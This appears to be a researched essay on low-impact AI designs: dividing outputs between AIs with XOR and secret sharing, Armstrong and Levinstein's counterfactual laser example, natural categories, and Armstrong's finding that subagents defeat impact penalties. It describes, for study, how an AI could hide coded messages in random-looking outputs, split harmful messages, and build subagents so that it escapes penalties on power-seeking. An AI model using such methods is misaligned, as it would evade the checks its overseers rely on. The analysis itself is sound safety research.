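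With three AIs, for example, the message might be 101 and the masks 011 and 100. The last AI outputs 101 XOR 011 XOR 100 = 010. Someone who has all three outputs computes 011 XOR 100 XOR 010 and gets 101.

Nobody can learn anything about D from any n − 1 of the outputs. If the last AI's output is missing, the others are answers to questions unrelated to D. If a mask is missing, each possible message fits the remaining outputs for exactly one value of that mask. In the example, losing the mask 100 leaves 011 and 010. The message is 101 if the missing mask was 100 and 000 if it was 001, and the other six values of the mask give the other six messages. All values of the mask are equally likely, so each message is as probable as it was before anyone saw the remaining outputs.

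With this method, each AI needs to assume only that one of the others will output noise. But if any AI fails to run, the message is lost. If each AI runs with probability 0.999, ten of them all run with probability about 0.99.

Shamir's general method tolerates failures. For k = 2, the secret is the value of a straight line at x = 0. Suppose the secret is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. If the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is 3 + 5x, and the pieces at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 6 and 4. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point fits every possible secret, each with a different slope, so it reveals nothing. For larger k, the line becomes a curve that k points determine.

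An AI in such a group needs a stronger false assumption. If any two of three pieces are enough to recover the secret, Alice has to act as if both other AIs will output noise, since either one's piece could reveal the secret when combined with hers. The group also needs a way to choose the slope. In ordinary secret sharing, a trusted dealer knows the secret and makes the pieces. Without a dealer, the AIs could take the slope from the answer to a hard question, but each would then have to know the secret to compute its own piece.

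### When the second question is flawed

The proof assumed exactly even odds on H. Suppose instead that people think H is yes with probability 0.6 and Q is yes with probability 0.5. If Q is yes, Alice outputs 1 only when H is no, which has probability 0.4. If Q is no, Alice outputs 1 only when H is yes, which has probability 0.6. An output of 1 therefore lowers the probability that Q is yes from 0.5 to 0.4, and an output of 0 raises it to 0.6.

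The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.971 bits at either 0.4 or 0.6. Alice's output thus leaks 1 − 0.971, or about 0.03 bits.

Even a leak this small can matter, because the penalty depends on what people do with it. If the officials saw only Alice's output and evacuated with a probability equal to the one they assigned to an eruption, an output of 1 would change the chance of evacuation by 0.1. At μ = 10 she would lose a full point, so giving the output would be no better than staying silent. Leaks also add up. Each such output is the opposite of the true answer 60 per cent of the time. If she answered the same Q a hundred times, each time with a new H, the bit she output less often would be the true answer about 97 per cent of the time.

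The designers can make a lopsided H more balanced by taking the XOR of the answers to several such questions. If the questions are independent and each has a 0.6 probability of a yes, the XOR of two is yes with probability 0.48. With three, the probability is 0.504, and the leak falls to about 0.00005 bits.

A correlation between H and Q causes a different failure. Suppose each is equally likely to be yes or no, but they have the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Alice's output still reveals nothing about Q, since it is 1 with probability 0.4 whatever Q is. Bob's output now gives information about Q, because a yes to H makes a yes to Q 60 per cent likely. Using one H for two important questions is also unsafe, because the XOR of Alice's two outputs cancels H and reveals whether the two questions have the same answer.

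### H is a fact

Bob's output is a coin flip only to someone who can't answer H. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish uncertainty about a coin that nobody has seen from uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Calculation can settle only the second, but even odds on the digit are reasonable until someone does the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a good reasoner with no way to predict a late digit should give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10 per cent. Five of the ten are odd, so the probability of an odd digit is about 50 per cent.

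H could therefore be a digit of pi that nobody has computed. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits, which took nearly 110 days to compute on a single server. But anyone who computes the chosen digit can turn Alice's output into the answer to Q, even if Bob never ran.

*LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes a real message that was divided in a very similar way, in a puzzle Rivest set in 1999 for an anniversary at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He published the XOR of the message with a number that anyone could in principle calculate by starting from 2 and squaring repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers in parallel doesn't help. Rivest had a shortcut because he knew the prime factors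 of n. His published string corresponds to Alice's output, and the result of the squarings corresponds to H.

The puzzle needed about 80 trillion squarings, and Rivest designed it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for a little over three years. A second team, with purpose-built hardware, needed two months. Rivest explains in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that nobody had found a way to avoid the squarings, but the resources needed for each one had fallen much more than he predicted. He then set a new puzzle, which should take at least 15 years according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

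An output that is harmless now may therefore become readable within the period that an impact penalty covers, or it may be readable at once. A reader objected under *high impact from low impact* that people might get the missing half by another route. This objection is stronger for H than for a coordinate, because H is by definition a question that AIs can answer, so anyone with another capable AI can ask it. If r is the chance that the officials learn the answer to H without Bob, Alice raises the chance of evacuation by 0.5 × r. She then stays silent once r exceeds 0.2 at μ = 10, or 0.02 at μ = 100.

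The remedy in the asteroid case was to add noise at the input of the combining device. That isn't enough here if people can see Alice's output, because anyone can work out the XOR of two bits on paper. A real coin flip would be better than a hard question, because no later computer could calculate the result. The designers could record the result in two sealed devices and give one to each AI. Bob would then only be repeating a bit he had been given, so a sealed envelope containing that bit could replace him.

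### Who has to be able to read it?

Whether Alice's output counts as low impact depends on the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to state this exactly. They take a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The information that one thing gives about another is the drop in uncertainty that the best rule in V can achieve:

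I_V = (uncertainty without the evidence) − (uncertainty with it).

If V contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary measure from information theory. Their example is an intercepted message in code. By the ordinary measure, it contains a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, but it contains almost none for a reader who can't break the code. If yes and no are equally likely for both Q and H, Alice's output contains 1 bit of information about Q when V includes a way to answer H, and 0 when it doesn't. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same dependence on the observer central to its theory. It gives the example of a good pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string. Without the key, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the string from a random one.

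The difference matters for only some impact penalties. A penalty on variables such as whether the town is evacuated depends on what people will do. Even a perfect predictor would calculate an impact of 0, because it would foresee that people can't read Alice's bit and will ignore it.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a penalty based on detection, which gives a different result. The AI estimates what an unbounded version of itself could find out from traces in the later world, perhaps 50 years on. The fewer traces this ideal predictor needs before the data become, on average, more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis (the AI ran, or it didn't) as under the other, the larger the impact. Suppose Alice gives masked answers to four questions, and a random source would otherwise have produced the four bits. The ideal predictor can calculate the answers to every H and learn the answers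 to every Q from later events, so it can work out exactly which four bits a reliable Alice would output. The random source would produce those bits once in 16 times. The ratio of 16 is above the threshold of ten, so four bits are enough to detect her. To people who can't answer the H questions, the four bits are equally likely whether they came from Alice or the random source.

If the designers judge Alice's output by what people can infer from it, she can answer Q, but an AI could also leave a coded message for a later AI without penalty. If they judge it by what an ideal predictor could infer, they penalise both the coded message and the useful answer. The reasonable choice is to consider what can be inferred by everyone likely to see the output during the period that matters, including other AIs but not Bob. The designers then again have to find an H that Bob can answer and no other available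 AI can.

### Messages and physical acts

Any message can be written in bits, so AIs can divide any message in this way, including a harmful one. In the world that Alice assumes, her output is noise to everyone, so her penalty is the same whether the output hides a volcano forecast or the design of a weapon. The division therefore limits the content of the combined message no better than the special output channel that Armstrong was trying to avoid. Inspecting the outputs separately won't reveal a harmful message, because each output looks random. Malkin notes that no scheme of this kind can make every share shorter than the secret, so dividing a long message doesn't make the outputs short either.

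None of this shows that AIs can divide every physical act. Half of a masked message has no effect because someone or something must combine it with the other half before acting on it. But a robot that knocks down half a wall has already had an effect, and physical effects can also add up until they pass a threshold. Designers can divide a physical act if the AIs send their parts of the instruction to a machine that does nothing until it has received the whole instruction, as they did with the laser.

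Physical parts are harder to divide than data. In Shamir's example, eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six scientists can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. If the cabinet has a combination lock instead, Shamir's method divides the combination so that each scientist holds one number no longer than the combination.

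Armstrong called the reader's idea an "interesting generalisation" and said the next step was to let the AIs interact more with the world while keeping their impact low.

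## Two robots that can see each other

In the asteroid design, Alice and Bob send numbers to a laser without observing each other. Suppose instead that each controls a robot that walks to the laser and turns one of its two dials. Alice still has to act as if Bob were off, but now she can see his robot working. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that their design fails here. Each AI would need complicated explanations for what it saw, its behaviour would probably become undefined, and it would probably stop being a low-impact laser aimer.

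### Explaining away the other robot

Alice knows that Bob is running, but she plans only for worlds that fit what she has seen and in which he is off. At first, these are ordinary worlds in which Bob failed to start. After she meets his robot, they must contain something that looks just like it.

Suppose that, with Bob off, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone has built a lookalike of his robot as a hoax, and a 1 in a million chance that a fault in Alice's camera makes her see one. Once Alice sees the robot, the probability of a hoax, given that Bob is off, is about 91 per cent, and the probability of a faulty camera is about 9 per cent. If she tests the camera and it works, only the hoax is left. She then plans for a world in which strangers are tampering with the laser, and she might try to keep Bob's robot away from it.

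If ¬Y means only that the gas in the wire erased Bob's start code, there is still a remote chance that the gas then wrote the same code again. Once Alice has ruled out every more likely explanation, she has to accept this one and treat Bob's coordinate as real. The penalty then makes her withhold her own.

Armstrong took this kind of reasoning further in *The president didn't die*, a post from June 2015. In the post, designers have an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April, and they want it to behave equally well if the president lives. One failed solution is to make the AI assume that the president died, whatever the evidence. The AI must then believe in a conspiracy to hide the death, and each failed search for the conspirators makes them seem more powerful. Evidence that nobody could have faked would convince the AI that the laws of physics are wrong.

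Another failed solution, which Armstrong credits to Daniel Dewey, lets the AI learn normally but switches the one fact in its model before each prediction. Suppose the president's death would have made nuclear war inevitable and turned Paris into a crater. The AI sees an intact army barracks in Paris but acts as if the city were a crater, and digs for the barracks under rubble that isn't there. If the same method were applied to Alice, she might record the position of Bob's robot accurately and then walk into it.

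### A robot with two behaviours

Alice can also build a robot and leave it to act for her, and her score ignores what the robot does if Bob is on. *high impact from low impact* already warned that the robot might then behave "completely crazily". Suppose there are 1,000 things the robot could do on meeting Bob's robot, and only one of them is to keep aiming the laser. Alice could write 1,000 programs that differ only in which of these things the robot does, and her goal gives her no reason to pick the one that people want.

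This can happen even if the program doesn't mention Bob. In the presidential example, the vice-president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office. The AI could follow the rule "launch a coup if the vice-president becomes president" or the rule "launch a coup on 2 April". If the president dies on 1 April, both rules have the same effect and prevent the war, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the AI. If the president lives, the AI does nothing under the first rule and overthrows a harmless government under the second.

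Forbidding the robot to use the fact that Bob is on doesn't help, since it can respond to things that nearly always accompany him, such as footprints or a dial that turns by itself. In Armstrong's version, the AI relies on news reports of the president's death. Designers could instead list the facts the robot may use to make decisions, but the robot could still decide to build another AI that finds out whether Bob is on and acts accordingly.

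### An observer who can't guess the assumption

Armstrong proposed a repair in April 2015. Alice can't foresee every situation her robot will meet, so a robot that is harmless with Bob off is probably harmless fairly generally. If it behaves the same with Bob on, it should remain harmless.

To ensure this, Armstrong added a third part to Alice's goal, alongside her task and her penalty. He imagined a superintelligent observer who sees everything Alice outputs, including the robot's program. The observer knows that she assumed some event would not happen, but not which event. Alice must produce a robot that wouldn't let even this observer deduce that the event was Bob being on.

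The method comes from *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which Armstrong posted in March 2015. In its example, a parent sends a child to play quietly and promises to check. The child knows that the parent will look in only at midnight, so the child can either play quietly all evening or make noise until 23:59, keep silent for two minutes and start again. Anyone who heard the two-minute silence could work out that something happens at midnight, but quiet play all evening gives no such clue. Quiet play would also still make sense if the parent cancelled the check, whereas the two-minute silence would be pointless.

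A robot with special instructions for meeting Bob's robot would fail this test, while one that walks around any moving obstacle would pass. But the observer could also learn a lot from Alice's task alone. If a robot sets one dial of a laser and ignores the other, the observer could infer that somebody else will set the second dial, and then guess that Alice had assumed they were absent. A strict version of the test might therefore reject the robot that the designers want.

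Armstrong lost confidence in the method for a different reason. He imagined an AI that builds a subagent to make paperclips, under the restriction that every paperclip must contain gold. To hide the restriction, the AI could tell the subagent to make paperclips of a certain market value, and the subagent would find that gold was the best material. Or it could tell the subagent not to purify its iron, which would leave a few atoms of gold in each paperclip. Neither instruction mentions gold, but they lead to very different behaviour. Armstrong added a note that the method "doesn't seem to work, as stated", and told a reader that he no longer thought it had much potential.

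### Grue

In July 2015 he tried restricting the robot's goal instead. Alice would have to write the goal in "natural categories", which means roughly that Bob must not appear in the definition of any variable she uses.

Armstrong and Levinstein give the concept "nothing happens if ¬Y, nuclear war if Y" as an example of what this has to exclude. When Bob is off, a robot with the goal of making this concept true behaves exactly like a robot with the goal of avoiding nuclear war, but when Bob is on, it starts a nuclear war.

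The concept looks artificial, but it is hard to say exactly why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with an invented colour, "grue", which Armstrong adapts in *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015). In a simple form of Armstrong's version, an object is grue if it is green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" if it is blue by day and green by night. Both words seem odd because their definitions join two unrelated cases, but green would seem odd for the same reason to a person who had grown up with grue and bleen, since they could define it as "grue by day and bleen by night". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a text from the University of Notre Dame, makes this point about Goodman's own version, in which the colour depends on whether anyone has observed the object yet. It also considers the reply that only natural properties support reliable predictions, which leaves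 open how to recognise a natural property.

Armstrong answers that naturalness depends on the evidence people can expect to find. They can see an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can read a clock without looking at the object. To tell whether an object is currently grue, they normally have to know both its colour and the time.

Armstrong imagines a planet where grue is a natural category. Several green suns are always visible there, and a large blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds look green until the blue sun rises, and then they look blue. The inhabitants can recognise a diamond by its hardness, so they can know that it is grue without knowing the time or how it looks at that moment. Their grue corresponds roughly to what people on Earth call white.

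There is the same difference between nuclear war and the concept that involves Bob. People could learn about a war from the news without having heard of Bob, but they could hardly learn whether "nothing if Bob is off, war if he is on" was true without finding out about both the war and Bob.

### The variance formula

*Grue, bleen, and natural categories*, another post from July 2015, turns this into a formula. Let Z be a variable that is either true or false, and let E be the evidence that people expect to find. The measure of how unnatural Z is with respect to Bob is

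Variance over E of log [ P(Y ∧ Z | E) · P(¬Y ∧ ¬Z | E) / ( P(Y ∧ ¬Z | E) · P(¬Y ∧ Z | E) ) ],

where ∧ means "and". The fraction in the square brackets is the odds of Z if Bob is on, divided by the odds of Z if he is off. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The variance measures how much the logarithm of this fraction changes from one possible piece of evidence to another.

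Evidence about Bob alone changes neither of the two odds. Evidence about Z alone multiplies both by the same number, so the fraction stays the same. If we expect only these two kinds of evidence, the variance is zero and Z is a natural category. Z may still depend on Bob, as long as no evidence changes the strength of that dependence.

Suppose Bob has no effect on whether a nuclear war breaks out. A calm news report and an alarming one are equally likely, and the probability of war is 0.1 after the calm report and 0.5 after the alarming one. Let C be true if there is peace and Bob is off, or if there is war and Bob is on.

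| Variable | News report | Odds if Bob is on | Odds if Bob is off | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Calm | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| War | Alarming | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Calm | 1/9 | 9 | 1/81 |
| C | Alarming | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For war, the natural logarithm is 0 after either report, so the variance is 0. For C, it is about −4.4 after the calm report and 0 after the alarming one, so the variance is about 4.8. Alice may therefore use war, but not C, in the robot's goal.

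In practice the variance is never exactly zero. Armstrong points out that somebody will always write something like "either the object is green and the sun hasn't set, or neither is true", which is evidence about the combination but not its parts. The designers therefore have to accept a low variance, and he found no principled way to decide how low. A low variance also lets in variables that are almost always natural but equal C in a few rare cases. To exclude these, Armstrong required that nobody could split the variable into more natural parts, but he wasn't certain that his definition achieved this.

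A powerful AI could also change which categories are natural. It could shut everything in boxes, smash the clocks and put bleen detectors everywhere, so that people could easily tell that an object was bleen but not that it was blue. For the asteroid, Armstrong fixed E in advance as a random sample of space at the moment the two AIs start. The sampling is purely theoretical, so neither AI can interfere with it.

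### The factor of 100

Natural categories still don't guarantee a safe robot, because Alice only makes sure that it behaves well on average in worlds where Bob is off. The robot might behave terribly in a situation that almost never arises in those worlds but arises all the time when Bob is on. *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact* therefore limits how much the probabilities may differ between the two cases:

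1/100 ≤ P(all Z_j = a_j | Y) / P(all Z_j = a_j | ¬Y) ≤ 100.

The Z_j are the variables in the robot's goal. The limit applies to every combination of their values a_j, so the probability that any one variable takes a given value cannot change by more than a factor of 100.

This is meant to stop the robot from reacting to its partner. With Bob on, the chance that Alice's robot sees another robot at the laser may be 0.99. With Bob off, it is about 0.000011, using the figures for the hoax and the faulty camera. The ratio is about 90,000, so Alice can't mention the sighting in the goal, and her robot has no motive to change its behaviour when it sees the other robot.

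"The asteroid hits Earth" stays within the limit because this version of the example uses the imperfect laser, which cuts the chance of a collision only about tenfold. The near-certain collision in the original example would break the limit, because there Bob's coordinate makes Earth's survival about a thousand times more likely.

One reader thought the robot's instructions contradicted each other. Its decisions must not depend on whether Bob is on, so it can't reason that aiming is harmless because he is off. But if it allows for the possibility that he is on, aiming has a high impact and it should do nothing. Armstrong agreed that the two aims are in tension when Bob is on. The limit resolves this only because it is loose enough to count a tenfold fall in the chance of a collision as a small change.

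The limit is equally loose about everything else. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 in 10,000 with Bob off, the limit allows it to be 1 in 100 with Bob on. If it is 1 in 100 with Bob off, it can be 99 in 100 with Bob on, because the probability of peace then falls from 99 in 100 to 1 in 100, which is also within the limit. Alice's ordinary penalty is much stricter, but it applies only to the worlds in which Bob is off.

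Armstrong expected two of the likely failures to be mild. If Alice can't design a robot that satisfies all the conditions, she does nothing. If she finds a way to avoid having a larger impact, she becomes an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. The failure of the rule against splitting variables is dangerous, because nothing then determines how the robot behaves when Bob is on.

### Robots that build more robots

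A reader tried to get around the rules with a third machine. The robot's goal could be to build another AI, a sub-subagent, that does something drastic if and only if Bob is on. Building it would be enough to achieve the goal, whether Bob was on or off. Armstrong replied that the rules excluded any such "if and only if". The reader then restated the goal without referring to Bob, as "create a sub-subagent with source code S", where S is a fixed string of symbols.

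Armstrong answered that this variable can still be split. Suppose S is the code of an AI that starts a nuclear war if Bob is on. With Bob on, a later war would be evidence that the robot had created S, and with Bob off it would not. The reader pointed out that the same is true of the task people want done. The asteroid's destruction by the laser is evidence for the correctness of Alice's coordinate only when Bob has supplied the other one. A rule that excludes S for this reason would also exclude aiming the laser.

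The discussion found a way to separate the two, which is for Alice to use "the asteroid hits Earth", whose probability changes only tenfold, instead of "the laser hits the asteroid". But then the rules only limit how far the probability of an important event can move, and, as one comment says, a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war is not safe. The same comment considers a series of AIs that each slightly raise the probability of the wanted event, but finds no way to stop them from also raising the probability of S.

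Armstrong's proposed answer was to reduce the factor from 100 to about 2 and exempt the asteroid's deflection by conditioning on A, the announcement a week later that the asteroid has missed. The ratio to be limited is then

P(all Z_j = a_j | Y, A) / P(all Z_j = a_j | ¬Y, A),

which must lie between 1/2 and 2. Among the worlds with the announcement, a war with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could become no more likely than 1 in 5,000.

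But the exemption leaves another gap. If nuclear war broke out within the week, there might be nobody left to make the announcement. The comparison would leave out worlds with such a war, so the limit would not apply to them. The designers could tell the robot to ensure the announcement happens, but Armstrong and Levinstein call that instruction "very dangerous", because an announcement is only loosely connected to what people want. In the same thread, Armstrong conceded that the problem the reader had raised "might be the fatal flaw" and said he needed to think more.

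### Later work

Armstrong noted at the top of the July 2015 post that it was unclear and that he would have to redo it soon. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, which he announced in 2017, still offers no solution. They write that there is no easy way to distinguish natural categories from unnatural ones and that research is "ongoing", and they refer readers to the 2015 posts.

No later solution seems to have appeared. *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong's running index of his posts, records his "big doubts" about the method behind the April repair. The index links to posts up to early 2018, including several on subagents, but none of the titles suggests a new version of the July repair.

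Armstrong continued to work on the more general question of how an AI should extend its concepts to new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the examples are what should happen to the concept of mass when an AI learns about special relativity, and whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Extending "low impact" from a world without Bob to a world with him is the same kind of problem. In 2022 Armstrong was still discussing when such extensions are possible and whether there is only one correct way to make them.

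## An agent that builds a second agent

In the cases so far, people divided the work between two AIs, but an agent can also divide the work itself. If an impact penalty stops it from doing something, it may build a second agent, or subagent, to do it instead. In 2020 Armstrong showed that building a subagent defeats much of a newer kind of impact penalty, which measures changes in what an agent is able to do.

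### Penalties on ability

The coarse-grained measure in the first section compares two states of the world, while a penalty on ability compares what the agent could achieve from each. Taking over a factory lets an agent achieve many goals that it couldn't before, and smashing a vase prevents it from achieving any goal that requires the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed such a penalty under the name attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a list of test goals in addition to its task. The agent never has to pursue them. For each test goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the highest total score that the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Later scores count for less, by a factor γ (a number below 1) for each step of delay. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for an action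 is

R(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose there are three test goals, and the agent could score 10, 10 and 5 on them if it did nothing now. An action that changes these scores to 10, 4 and 7 has a penalty of (0 + 6 + 2)/25 = 0.32.

The formula uses the stepwise baseline from the first section, not the inaction baseline, in which the agent has never acted.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna's 2018 work on baselines, has one test goal for every possible state of the world, which is to reach that state. Let Q_k(s) measure how easily the agent can reach state k from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks by the factor γ for each step it still needs. If s′ is the baseline state and w a fixed weight, the penalty is

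R = w Σ_k max(0, Q_k(s′) − Q_k(s)).

Only losses of ability count here, whereas attainable utility preservation counts gains too. Turner and colleagues justify counting gains with the example of an agent whose designers are about to shut it down. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. Hiding in the factory would preserve its abilities, which is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide.

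They tested the penalty in small grid puzzles. In one, the agent had to reach a square without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be permanently stuck. The test goals were random, so they contained no information about crates or about what people wanted, yet five of them were enough to prevent side effects. An agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals apparently stays able to pursue many others.

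### The red button and the blue button

Armstrong's example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) takes place on a grid. The agent, called the builder here, moves one square per turn and can handle anything in the eight squares around it. The parts of a second robot lie beside it. The builder's task is to get a robot onto a blue button. The task score is 1 when any robot first reaches the button, discounted by a factor of γ for each turn taken.

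There is one test goal, which is to get any robot onto a red button. The builder starts eight turns away from it, so its ability on the test goal is γ⁸. If the builder does nothing, nothing in this world changes, and the inaction baseline stays at γ⁸ throughout. In the first version of the example, only gains in ability count:

R = max(0, Q_red(s) − γ⁸).

A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns, but it passes beside the red button. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and keeps the builder at least eight turns from the red button. When μ is high, the builder takes the winding corridor.

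The agent does better by building a subagent and sending it down the short corridor. The figures below assume γ = 0.9 and a subagent that takes five turns to build.

| Plan | Turns to blue button | Task score | Builder's highest ability on red | Largest penalty in any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder takes short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Builder takes winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 |
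| Subagent takes short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0 |

When the subagent stands next to the red button, it could step onto the button in one turn. But the penalty depends on what the builder could do, and the builder is still eight turns away. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

If the example had no one-way door next to the blue button, the end of the winding corridor would also be close to the red button, and the builder would incur a penalty on either route. Building the subagent would then be its best way to avoid a penalty.

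In this grid the red button does nothing, so no harm results. Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix* (2020) has a version with more at stake. Alcoves along a corridor contain devices that permanently give a robot the ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. A builder under a strong penalty zigzags along the corridor so that it never gets closer to an alcove than it was at the start. Its subagent walks straight into an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

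### Why the builder gives up control

The trick fails if the subagent obeys orders. Suppose the builder could shout "go south" when the subagent is beside the red button. The builder could then get a robot onto the button in one turn, so its own ability would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. An obedient subagent's abilities in effect count as the builder's own, so the penalty covers them. To escape the penalty, the builder has to program the subagent in advance and make the program hard to change.

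The subagent is still restricted in some ways. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, where any robot going that way has to step on it. The builder could then best pursue the test goal by waiting for the subagent to arrive, and the builder's ability to achieve that goal would rise with every step the subagent took. The subagent therefore has to take the long way round.

Armstrong clarifies the remaining restriction by changing the test goal so that it is achieved only when a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross the button if it pauses there for one extra turn, since its program guarantees an even number. The builder can't do the same, because its ability is defined as what it would achieve if it switched to the test goal, and then it wouldn't pause. The subagent only has to avoid bringing about certain results, while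 the builder must not become able to bring them about.

So with the inaction baseline, the subagent turns a penalty on ability into something like the coarse-grained measure, which measures results. The penalty still restricts the agent, but only weakly if the test goals are few or random, since nobody chose them to detect a seizure of power.

### Losses and gains

The obvious fix is to measure the joint ability of the builder and the subagent, which would be a group test as described in the first section. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define it, because the designers would have to specify in advance what counts as a subagent. For example, the builder could achieve its aim by rolling a boulder down the corridor. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning south, just as the subagent's program keeps it from turning south, so it is hard to say why the subagent "could have" pressed the red button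 and the boulder couldn't.

Even without a definition, it is possible to work out when the builder's own penalty also limits the pair. For any test goal, the two robots working together can achieve at least as much as the builder can with the subagent following its fixed program, since following that program is one of the things they could do together. So

ability of the pair ≥ ability of the builder.

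A penalty on losses gets smaller as ability rises. The pair's penalty is therefore no larger than the builder's, and if the builder avoids losing ability, the pair does too. A penalty on gains gets larger as ability rises, so the builder's penalty can be zero while the pair's is very large. The builder's penalty then limits only how far the pair actually achieves the test goals.

A second grid shows how the penalty on losses can still apply. The builder starts 15 turns from the red button, with an ability of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, and must give its own legs to the subagent, so it can no longer reach the button itself. If the subagent is independent, the builder's ability drops to zero whether the subagent never visits the button or goes there and uses it up. The builder can avoid the penalty only by keeping the subagent obedient and close enough to send to the button.

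Attainable utility preservation penalizes both losses and gains in an agent's ability to achieve its test goals, so an agent that builds a subagent must avoid both. In a grid where the baseline value for reaching the red button is γ⁸ and only the subagent can move, the subagent must be ready to go to the button on request but must always take exactly eight turns to get there. With many test goals, it would have to meet many such conditions at once. Armstrong expects a capable subagent to manage this, and notes that it needn't reduce the penalty to zero. Since any useful action probably has some penalty, the subagent only has to bring a smaller penalty than the alternatives.

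The stepwise baseline is much easier to defeat. Once the subagent exists, the builder does nothing from then on. The penalty at each step then compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty. To avoid this, the builder assembles the subagent as a robot without legs, programs it to stay idle for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. At every point, the builder's best plan for the test goal is still to walk to the red button on its own, so its ability to achieve that goal never changes.

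More generally, the subagent could dismantle itself if the builder starts pursuing a test goal on the next turn, and otherwise carry out the task. Q_i(s, build) is the score the builder would get if it built the subagent and then pursued goal i. The subagent would disappear in that case, so Q_i(s, build) = Q_i(s, ∅) and the penalty is zero. Carrying out the task must not serve any test goal better than the builder could alone, because the builder's best way to pursue that goal would then be to leave the subagent running. A robot whose conduct depends on whether Bob is on follows the same kind of program, but here the condition is the builder's own behaviour.

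Designers can extend the stepwise comparison by simulating several steps of doing nothing after each action. Armstrong accepts that the subagent is then no longer completely free, because the builder does nothing after building it, as in the simulation. The result is in effect an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does. If the simulation covers only a few steps, the subagent could presumably stay idle until those steps are over.

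Armstrong's overall results depend on both the measure and the baseline.

| What the penalty counts | Does a subagent defeat it with a stepwise baseline? | And with an inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses of ability | Yes | No |
| Gains of ability | Yes | Mostly |

He points out that a subagent can escape the half of the penalty that limits the AI's power. This is the more important half, because designers worry mainly about an AI that becomes too powerful.

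### Restricting one's own future

An agent can also lower the penalty without building a subagent. Armstrong argues more generally that when a penalty is defined by an agent's possible future actions, the agent can lower it by restricting those actions. In the first grid, the builder could modify itself so that it can't turn while walking. It could then take the short corridor right past the red button, because it could no longer step sideways onto the button.

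This cruder version avoids only the penalty on gains. A builder that can't turn can no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses would apply. A subagent allows finer adjustment because it can be programmed to keep the builder's ability at exactly the baseline level. In the extreme case, the builder is sealed inside its own subagent, which is programmed to obey the builder's orders in circumstances that will never arise. The penalty then measures the abilities of a sealed builder that never gives an order.

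### Turner's replies

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called this problem the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He thought the fault was in the formula rather than the idea, since an agent's own power seemed like something people should be able to define exactly. He also noted that the example implicitly gives the builder extra abilities, such as writing any program it likes for the subagent. Armstrong replied that a robot that can manipulate whatever is next to it already has those abilities.

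Another reader argued that the penalty fails because it can't distinguish a subagent from a person. When a child breaks a vase, people decide who is responsible by considering the child's age and much else, and the reader expected a robust measure to need similar detail. Turner thought responsibility was a distraction and said that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

His main proposal was to drop the separate test goals and use the agent's own task instead. The subagent trick works because the builder can become much better at its task while its measured ability on the test goals stays the same. If the test goal is the task, the two can't come apart. The revised penalty is proportional to

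max(0, V(after a) − V(after ∅)),

where V is the highest task score that the agent could expect from the next state onwards. Reward that it earns immediately doesn't count, and nor do losses, because an agent that uses up an opportunity to earn reward has not gained power.

Armstrong found a way around this version too. Suppose a subagent takes ten turns to build. If the builder finishes on turn 10, the subagent keeps both robots idle for one turn and starts the task on turn 12. If the builder pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the subagent also starts on turn 12. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected score at each turn, so no step incurs a penalty. Once the subagent exists, the builder does nothing.

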